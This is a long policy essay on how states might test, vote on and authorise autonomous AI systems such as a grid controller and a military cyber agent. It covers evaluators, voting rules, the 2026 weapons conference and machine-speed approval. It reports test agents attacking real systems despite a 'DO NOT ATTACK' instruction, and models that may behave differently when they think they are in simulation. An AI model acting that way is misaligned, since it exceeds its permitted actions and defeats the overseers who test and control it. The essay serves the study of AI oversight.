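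The AISI team recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. An approval body should adopt that rule and give clean results less weight. A result also covers only the behaviour the testers looked for. By April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had tested four models for sabotage and confirmed no instances (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). That result gave no warning of what agents would do when given a hard hacking task and an internet connection.

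An applicant could get round the problem by collecting evidence in real service before giving the system any power. The grid controller could run beside the existing relays for a year and record what it would have done. The military agent could propose each break-in and leave the decision to an officer. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, similarly recommends starting agents on low-risk tasks and giving them more autonomy as confidence grows. A trial year would still contain few emergencies, and an agent that only makes proposals never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions.

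### Limits, stopping and updates

An instruction to the model is a weak limit. AISI's researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An applicant should rely on limits that hold even if the model does not follow instructions, such as minimal permissions or a gateway that blocks forbidden connections. According to Kumari, Nvidia has proposed a hardware watchdog that works separately from the agent and its host software.

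Engineers can easily restrict the grid controller this way by wiring it only to certain switches. The military agent cannot have a fixed list of permitted addresses, because it has to follow the intruder to whatever machines the intruder uses. A gateway could still limit how many foreign machines the agent contacts and cut every connection after an hour. Neither limit would have protected the clinic, because the agent needed only four servers and eleven minutes.

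Examiners should ask for measured times for stopping the system. In July 2026 AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, which is quick for an organisation not expecting trouble. But the alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents began misbehaving, and it came from general network monitoring that happened to detect the anonymity service an agent was using. The application should therefore give the time from the first wrong action to the alert as well as the time from the alert to the halt. It should also describe the state the system leaves behind, because if someone stops the grid controller halfway through an emergency, the old relays have to take over at once.

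An update that looks minor from its version number can still change behaviour in either direction. In AISI's scenarios, attempted attacks almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but rose from zero to 7 percent of runs between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Replacing or retraining the model, adding tools, widening its permissions or weakening its filters should therefore void the approval until the applicant has repeated the tests. Voiding it after every change would be dangerous, though, because the operator of a grid controller has to be able to repair a security hole the same day. The approval could list in advance the repairs that need only a notice afterwards. Retesting after other changes is practical, because thirty ranges could complete 3,000 eleven-minute runs in less than a day. The body would also need a way to check that the version in service is the one it approved.

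### Two precedents: aircraft and weapons

Aviation authorities require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is too rare for testing to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need to fly 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead build in redundancy and calculate the risk from failure data for individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

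Redundancy works poorly for software, because two copies of a program make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Aviation authorities therefore require a strict development process for software rather than a failure probability. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training.

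The idea of an independent second system does carry over. The AI controller could send a command to open the link, and a simple relay would block it unless the frequency had actually fallen below a fixed threshold. Engineers could certify the relay by the old methods, and the neighbours would not have to trust the AI about whether the frequency had fallen.

Aviation also shows how countries can share the work. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept another state's certificate of airworthiness if the rules it was issued under are at least as strict as the international minimum. Large aviation authorities also accept many of each other's findings when they certify a new design. If the four grid states had a common standard, one of them could examine the controller for all four.

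The system depends on trust, which the Boeing 737 MAX damaged. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the US regulator, and key officials there did not know how much more powerful Boeing had made the software during development. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An AI regime would face the same risk of regulators missing a significant change whenever an applicant described an update as minor.

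Weapons law requires much less evidence. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state makes this determination itself and does not have to publish the result or show it to anyone. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure. Reliability still matters to the legal answer, because a weapon that nobody can aim at a military target is unlawful. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that no binding standards govern how states validate military AI.

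Article 36 would therefore suit the military in the cyber case but do little for the third country. The certification proposed in Just Security goes further by requiring officials to report every decision, including refusals, to congressional committees with their reasons, but those committees are still part of the applicant's own government. An approval body could start from a national review, but it would need to see the test results behind that review.

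### Who runs the tests

The applicant knows the system best and can test it at the lowest cost. But it has an incentive not to find problems, and even an honest search can miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

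Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to outside audits in the United States when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to hiring an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems are fixed. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

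The Accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could examine similar models and reach results that nobody can compare. The auditors examine a company's controls, but not what a customer, such as a defence ministry, has built with the company's model.

A government laboratory could test models in more depth. In June 2026 a US executive order set up voluntary testing of new models for up to 30 days before release, with classified benchmarks for hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The order explicitly does not create a licensing system. Other governments could not rely on results from benchmarks they are not allowed to see.

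Several states could instead run a joint laboratory, which looks like the best choice for the grid case. Each neighbour could contribute a model of its own network and the emergencies it fears most, and the company would lose little by handing over its controller. In the cyber case, however, the military would be giving its hacking agent to foreign officials, some of whom might work for a country it later has to investigate.

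Resident evaluators can examine a system without taking it off the premises. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*). The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

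The redactions are already a problem. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers. Readers had to take METR's word for the conclusion. A government deciding whether to let a foreign AI agent into its networks would want more than that, though it may be acceptable when the evaluator has a good reputation and the reader has no say in the decision. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR has access to Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

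For the military agent, the founders could make approval conditional on the ministry admitting resident evaluators acceptable to the other member states. The ministry would run the thousands of routine tests itself, while the evaluators would watch, add scenarios the ministry had not seen and rerun a random sample of the tests. They would report failure rates, test conditions and stopping times, but would not disclose the agent's methods.

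## Who decides, and by what vote

Evaluators can report how often a military agent fails, but somebody still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The founders would have to choose which states decide, how many of them must agree, and whether a country that could be harmed gets a special say.

### Possible members

If all 193 members of the United Nations decided whether to approve a system, nearly every affected state would have a vote. But General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so giving the Assembly's votes legal force would require a new treaty. No military would show its hacking agent's test results to 193 governments, and many of those governments employ nobody who could interpret them.

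The UN Security Council can already bind every member state. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting no. A permanent member normally uses this veto to protect itself or a friend from Council action. If deployments needed the Council's approval, the veto would instead let China and the United States block each other's AI agents. The permanent members would then probably ignore the regime. They are also unlikely to give up the veto. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan's proposal to remove it for nuclear violations.

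A small group of states with strong cyber forces could understand the applications and meet quickly. But these states would also file most of the applications, so each would be tempted to approve the others' systems in return for votes on its own. An alliance has the further advantage that its members already share secrets. Under either arrangement, the third country in the cyber case would have a seat only if it belonged to the group.

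The founders could also divide the work between a technical secretariat, which examines each system, and a political board of member states, which votes. The European Union approves many new medicines in a similar way. Experts at the European Medicines Agency give an opinion, and the European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state. This is the best model for the cyber case, because a government would have to contradict the examiners to vote against a safe system. The grid case needs no new world body, since the four states that share the grid could decide together.

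### How existing bodies vote

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, because its members voted on one another's proposed exports. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask the others for an exception, and one objection could stop the sale. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States refused nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of a decade, including some its allies wanted. To keep the workload down, members could license less sensitive goods themselves.

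CoCom's members accepted the veto because they broadly agreed that the Soviet Union was the threat, and it was not a member. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and leaves export decisions to each government. A global approval regime would have to give rivals a say in each other's decisions, which Wassenaar's founders did not attempt.

Two arms-control treaties set deadlines as well as majorities for votes on inspections. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An absent member therefore in effect helps the inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, requires approval instead. Under Article IV, an inspection needs at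 least 30 yes votes from a 51-member council within 96 hours, so an absence in effect helps the state under suspicion.

According to NATO, a nuclear mission needs both explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Every ally except France sits in the group, which decides by consensus. These arrangements are alliance policy, and the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States keeps the power to use its own weapons outside NATO, and the guidelines the allies adopted in 1962 promised consultation only if time and circumstances allowed.

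An AI regime could copy the double approval. The board would permit a class of missions, and the applicant's own government would still have to order each deployment. But an exception for urgent cases would be dangerous, because almost every operation by the military agent is urgent.

### A worked vote

Suppose a board has ten members and imperfect evidence, so each member votes for a safe system with probability 0.9 and for an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the members decide independently, the chance that all ten approve a safe system is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If each approves with probability p, the chance of at least k yes votes is the sum of C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ over j from k to 10, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of ten.

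| Rule | Safe system passes | Unsafe system passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must approve | 35% | 0.0006% |
| Nine must approve | 74% | 0.01% |
| Seven must approve | 99% | 1% |
| Six must approve | 99.8% | 5% |
| It passes unless eight object | Almost 100% | 62% |

The last row applies the chemical treaty's rule to deployments, which would be a bad choice. The rule makes sense for inspections because an unnecessary inspection does limited harm, but an unsafe grid controller could black out a country.

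Requiring unanimity would keep out almost every unsafe system, but it would also reject most safe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, 200 of them for unsafe systems, a seven-vote rule would approve about 790 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones. Unanimity would approve about 279 safe systems and almost certainly no unsafe ones. Compared with the seven-vote rule, it would reject about 511 more safe systems to keep out about 2 more unsafe ones. That may be justified if an unsafe system could cause a war, but it is hard to justify if the worst outcome is a clinic losing its appointments for a day.

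### Allies vote together

The independence assumption is unrealistic. If the ten members form two blocs of five and each bloc votes as one, reaching seven yes votes requires both blocs. A safe system then passes 81 percent of the time (0.9²) and an unsafe one 9 percent (0.3²), nine times as often as when members vote independently. If seven members belong to one alliance and always vote together, the alliance decides alone, and an unsafe system passes 30 percent of the time.

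Countries may also vote to approve an ally's system regardless of the evidence. If three votes are guaranteed, an unsafe system needs only four of the other seven, and its chance of passing rises from 1 percent to about 13 percent.

Even members with no political ties would make the same mistake if they all relied on the same flawed test report. Suppose testing misses the fault in one of every ten unsafe systems, and members then judge those systems as if they were safe. Under the seven-vote rule, about 10 percent of unsafe systems would pass. Adding members would hardly help, but a second laboratory testing separately might catch the fault. Founders with a limited budget should probably pay for the laboratory before they add seats.

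### What say the affected state gets

The chemical treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on a challenge inspection. A similar rule for approvals would sensibly stop the applicant state from voting on its own system. Excluding the affected states as well would be a mistake in the grid case, because the three neighbours know best what would happen to their networks if the link opened.

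If the neighbours were only notified, they could adjust their own relays but could not refuse the controller. With a majority vote, two of them could approve it over the objection of the third, which might be the one to suffer a blackout. If each had a veto, a safe controller would pass 73 percent of the time and an unsafe one 2.7 percent, using the same probabilities as before. But a neighbour could use its veto to demand something unrelated, such as cheaper electricity. The states could reduce that risk by requiring any neighbour that objects to name a specific danger. The company could then fix it, for example by adding the simple relay that blocks the controller's command, and independent engineers would judge whether the fix worked.

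In the cyber case, the board would vote on a class of missions before anyone knew which country the intruder would use. Every member would have to consider that it might be the pursuer in one case and the host in another, which should encourage moderate rules. A member could ask for a veto over operations on its territory. If it got one, intruders would rent servers there, and the military agent would have to stop at the border. Without a veto, foreign agents could shut down machines in a member's cities under a permission it had voted against.

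A military in pursuit would probably accept no more than a vote on the class of missions, followed by prompt notice to the country where the agent acted. Notice would at least have let the clinic's government find out why the system was down and ask for help. A country outside the regime would not have agreed to any of this, however the members voted.

### The weapons conference of November 2026

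The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was a recent test of consensus on a closely related subject. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. They add rules by adopting protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003.

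Support for a new protocol looked overwhelming beforehand. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

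The parties considered three main plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested 15 days a year and a draft by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031.

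*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the American reasons for preferring a non-binding text. The United States argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is a good one, since a treaty with fixed technical thresholds would quickly become outdated, but a binding treaty can also allow states to revise its technical annexes.

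The conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but decisions required consensus, so Russia could block the agenda alone. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

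The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states backed such an instrument by the middle of the week. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, a term that few people seemed to understand. The majority then made several concessions, ending with an instrument that had both binding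 and non-binding elements.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

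Under the resulting mandate, government experts will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. They will write a text on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 whether the text should become a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of a possible text. But the experts also work by consensus, so the same few states can block that recommendation.

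Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and the week without an agenda supports his view.

A two-thirds or even a three-quarters majority rule would have changed the text, since 98 of 128 is 77 percent. The opponents would still have been free to build the same weapons, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's point of view that a protocol without the major powers would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unrestricted. Supporters of a treaty can reply that states banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by negotiating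 outside the convention, though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

Majority voting can produce rules without the consent of the strongest states, but it can't make those states apply for approval. Consensus keeps them in the negotiations but lets them strip the text of substance. If the founders of an approval regime also required consensus for individual applications, a single state could block any system it disliked, just as it can delay a conference over the order of speakers.

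### Rivals and each other's defences

That risk is most serious in the cyber case, because the intruder may work for a government with a seat on the board. That member would then be voting on whether the defence ministry may chase that member's spies. A rule against voting in one's own case would not exclude the member, because the board votes before anyone knows who will send the next intruder.

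On the ten-member board, one member that always votes no makes approval impossible under unanimity. Under the seven-vote rule, one such member lowers a safe system's chance of approval from 99 to 95 percent. Two lower it to 81 percent and three to 48 percent, and with four, no system can be approved. If the United States and China each had three reliable allies on the board, it might never approve a military agent for either country.

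The founders could make blocking harder by letting the secretariat's recommendation stand unless seven members voted to overturn it, so three hostile governments could not overturn it on their own. But the examiners would hold most of the power, and the rivals would fight over who appointed them. A milder version would require each no vote to cite a specific finding in the test results, as in the grid case. Governments could still invent technical objections, though independent experts could expose the weak ones.

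If approval were required only for actions with cross-border effects, rivals could not use their votes to disarm a country completely. A ministry could still defend its own network without approval, and a hostile vote would stop it only from pursuing intruders into other countries. Military planners may still consider that too much to give up, because an intruder whose own servers are safe can try again the next day.

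A larger board would be more legitimate but probably slower, and its members would be less willing to share secrets. The board would vote on classes of missions in advance, so delay matters less, and secrecy is a better reason than speed to keep the board very small.

A cyber regime would have the best chance if it began among states that already trust one another, as CoCom did, with each member allowing the others' approved agents to act on networks in its territory. The members could start with a threshold of seven votes out of ten and recruit some countries that host many servers but run few cyber operations of their own. Such a group could give real consent for its members' territory, but not for the clinic's country if that country had not joined.

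## How approval could keep up with machine speed

A board that votes on classes of missions can take weeks to decide on each class, while the systems it approves act in seconds. Four designs could address this difference in speed. A person could consent to each action, the board could authorise a class of actions in advance, the operator could act in an emergency and face a review afterwards, or the system could announce its plan and wait briefly for a veto. The choice depends mostly on how much time is actually available before the system must act.

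### How much time there is

Criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026).

Sometimes one criminal group breaks in and another takes over. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9 percent of the firm's investigations. The 22-second figure also doesn't show how soon the damage follows.

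Spies are in less of a hurry, and in Mandiant's espionage cases they went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. In the cyber case, the ministry can cut the intruder off at home within seconds, so only the pursuit abroad has to wait for approval. After months of spying, another hour's wait usually does little further harm, although an intruder who notices that he has lost access may wipe the four servers before anyone can copy the evidence.

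The grid controller has no such slack. On 28 April 2025 a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives the final sequence:

- 12:32:57: generators in Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnect.
- 12:33:16: another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz.
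- 12:33:17: another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces.
- 12:33:19: the frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

All of this took 24 seconds. The voltage had risen so high that generators disconnected, and each disconnection pushed it higher. Spanish operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand. At 12:32 they were using about 58 percent of its capacity and had no time to connect the rest. Grid operators' analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them, according to EPRI, an American electricity research institute. So a person in the control room could be looking at results from before the trouble started.

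Governments rarely publish how long they take to approve a cyber operation. The chemical weapons treaty gives its council 12 hours to stop an inspection, which is fast for diplomacy but about 25 times as long as the average criminal needs to spread through a network.

### Consent to each action

Under case-by-case approval, an operator submits a request that names the target, the planned effect and the likely side effects, and receives a yes or no for that one operation. The United States chose this design in August 2026 for its programme of private cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) requires two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, to review every proposal from a vetted company, and no company may act without written approval. The officials can't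 approve an operation that would probably kill or seriously injure someone or amount to a use of force. A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop and report immediately.

That procedure can work against criminal servers that stay in place for weeks, but it offers little protection to an affected state. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits all involve Americans or their computers, and its public text does not require anyone to notify the country where a server is located. Officials must also assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Nobody knows who sent the intruder in the cyber case, so a company could attack a spy agency under a permission meant for use against criminals.

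An earlier American rule gave other countries more say. President Obama issued the directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (PPD-20) in 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It required the president's approval for any operation reasonably likely to cause deaths, significant retaliation, or serious property, economic or diplomatic damage. Agencies also had to obtain consent from countries where they expected effects, except for military action that the president had approved, self-defence with notice afterwards, and cases where the president decided that the need was great enough. These exceptions were so wide that the clinic's country would still have depended on American judgement, but agencies had to seek consent by default. A multinational regime could keep that default and narrow the exceptions.

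An officer cannot approve each action separately when an agent sends thousands of requests an hour. The officer has to approve bundles instead, such as "all the servers this intruder is using", and each bundle is already a small standing authorisation.

### Standing authorisation within limits

Here the applicant submits a class of actions with its limits, and the board permits that class for a set period. The system then doesn't request approval when it acts.

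The United States moved to speed up approval of offensive cyber operations in 2018, when President Trump replaced PPD-20 with the memorandum NSPM-13. Lin's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022) explains that the old process required several departments, including Defense and State, to agree. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reports that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, described that process as "frozen solid". NSPM-13 allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reports that a White House official called the new process much quicker, although the official was assessing the administration's own policy and its text was secret.

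Delegation also left others uninformed. Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year, according to MeriTalk. Lin, citing The Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon could override State Department objections without the White House knowing, until the Biden administration moved to change this in 2022. Every member of a multinational board should therefore see the text of each standing authorisation and a record of its use.

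Some actions are too dangerous to authorise in advance. For some years, the commander of North American air defence had authority to use nuclear weapons against attacking Soviet bombers without asking the president. Lin notes that most people now consider such delegation a bad idea, because one use could escalate into many. He argues that most cyber operations have much smaller effects and don't need a president's approval, as long as the rules make clear which ones do.

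Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes in an article for the American think tank CEPA that governments authorise narrow categories of action in advance, such as blocking connections or isolating machines. Entering a third country's systems, however, would need a government's authorisation. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) also proposes deciding when a system is designed rather than when it acts, by setting limits in advance, defining when a person must take over and keeping records for auditors.

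The samples below go further than Baldoni's proposal because they let the military agent enter foreign machines, but only in countries that have agreed to this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Military agent | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Servers that are exchanging data with the intruder's tools on the ministry's network. The agent may not enter systems that serve the public. | The company's switches for 40 listed supply areas, and its end of one cross-border link |
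| Permitted effects | Copy the intruder's tools and connection records, and block his programs. The agent may not delete files or shut down a machine. | Cut up to 600 megawatts at home once the frequency falls below 49.2 hertz (normal is 50). Open the link only if it then falls below 48.7. |
| Geography | Member states that have accepted this authorisation | The company's own state, with effects in the three neighbouring states |
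| Duration | One hour and ten machines per operation; expires after 90 days | Ten minutes per emergency, then engineers take over; expires after one year |
| Stop conditions | The agent cannot tell who else uses the machine, it loses contact with the ministry, or the host state objects. | Voltage exceeds the agreed limit, or sensors disagree. The old relays then take over. |
| Reporting | Notice to the host state before entry; full log to the board within 24 hours | Automatic signal to all three neighbours at once; full log within 24 hours |

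These terms would probably have protected the clinic. The agent would have had to leave the shared server alone unless it could establish who else used it, and even then it could not have shut the server down. The drawback is that the intruder might keep control of the server, or mislead the agent about whether it has reached a stop condition. If the third country had not accepted the authorisation, the agent could not have entered, and the ministry would have had to ask that country for help.

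In the grid case, the terms determine who loses power first. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 300,000 homes use 450 megawatts, so the controller would cut power to those homes before it could disconnect the neighbour. The four governments would have made that choice months earlier, with time to argue about it. The controller would only decide which areas to cut, for example to spare a hospital. With tighter limits, a relay could do nearly everything the controller would be allowed to do.

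Any such list may omit new kinds of failure, such as the Iberian blackout, which ENTSO-E describes as the first of its kind in Europe. The three big losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, less than the 3,000 that continental operators plan for, so a plan based on the size of the loss would have missed the danger. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Cutting customers off can even raise the voltage, because the lines then carry less power. The sample therefore returns control to the relays when voltage is too high, but it includes that condition only because the blackout had already happened.

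### Emergency action with later review

An emergency rule lets an official act without the usual approval if they find that certain conditions are met, and reviewers examine the decision later. Such a rule in PPD-20 let the head of a department order an "emergency cyber action" in self-defence to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions. This was allowed only if ordinary network defence and police work were not enough. The action also had to be limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have the serious consequences that normally required presidential approval.

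The military agent would probably fail that test. A spy copying files does not obviously threaten lives or lasting damage, and the ministry could have disconnected him on its own network. The rule also required a department head to make a finding, which is hard to do in eleven minutes. If the founders let the agent make the finding itself, the exception could become normal practice.

Later review can also be slow. ENTSO-E set up its expert panel two weeks after the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the 49-member panel met 16 times, publishing the facts 158 days after the blackout and its final report after 326. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the work, and that independence is worth copying. But a faulty grid controller could repeat its mistake many times in 326 days. After each emergency use, the controller should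 hand over to the old relays until independent engineers have checked its log, ideally within a day or two, while the full inquiry continues.

### A human veto during a delay

With a veto, the system announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless someone objects before a deadline. Silence therefore counts as approval, even if the officer on duty is asleep or has 50 other plans to read.

For the military agent, a five-minute delay would use about a sixth of the average breakout time. That would be too slow to stop an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds, but the agent could disconnect infected machines at home while it waited to act abroad. An officer in the ministry and another in the host state could each hold a veto. If each spots a bad plan 70 percent of the time, at least one will spot it 91 percent of the time, provided they don't both rely on the agent's own summary. The host's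 officer could also find out who rents the servers, which the agent may be unable to do.

A host that protects the intruder would veto everything, so a host that objects should have to secure the servers itself within an hour. For the cyber case, combining a standing authorisation with a short delay in which the host can veto looks better than using either alone. In the grid case, even a ten-second delay could be too long during an emergency, so the controller would need a standing authorisation without a veto.

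### The dispute over meaningful human control

Whichever design the founders choose, critics will ask whether a person really controls the result. The standard they want is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the weapons talks in 2014. States have never agreed on a definition. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares several rival versions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, has an especially strict one, under which a commander must understand the situation at the target, have time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks for informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training, but does not insist on a way to intervene.

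If the campaigners' standard also applied outside warfare, both running cases would fail it, because the officer knew nothing about the four servers and no engineer can deliberate during a frequency collapse. A well-tested grid controller could meet the think tank's version. The military agent probably would not, because the officer gave the general order weeks before anyone could have known about the clinic.

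DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, proposes a looser test, under which control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test the system, when they operate it, or when they supervise it, but less involvement at one stage requires more at another. His example is a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It sometimes fires without a human decision because engineers have already programmed what counts as a threat.

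The ICRC doubts that control during development can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects a target. That doubt seems justified for the military agent, because engineers can describe an incoming shell in advance much better than they can describe every server an intruder might rent. Tests of language-model agents have also produced very different results under different conditions, so the understanding that DiNapoli requires is often missing.

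The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to control each action. Kahn defends that approach in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). She gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot has to keep hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer controls the plane better at that moment and a correction by the pilot could cause a crash. She also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. A person who approves everything the machine suggests slows the process without making it much safer.

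Even an attentive officer may be asked for approval too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time an AI requests permission for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) similarly argues that if a system shows a commander only one "best" target, he approves it instead of choosing. In the cyber case, an officer who received a request after six minutes would see four addresses labelled as the intruder's, but not the clinic or the option of calling the hosting company, and he would probably approve the request.

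Annett and Giordano propose instead building the commander's intentions into the software as constraints and priorities. Their article reports no test of the idea. Limits outside the model, such as a gateway, would be a safer way to set controls in advance. Final approval is still worth having when there is time, especially if the request lists the alternatives and what the agent does not know.

### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed

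President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Biden administration had also told its agencies, in a framework that DiNapoli quotes, not to use AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. Trump later rescinded Biden's framework on AI and national security, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Lima statement does not settle either running case, since neither involves nuclear weapons.

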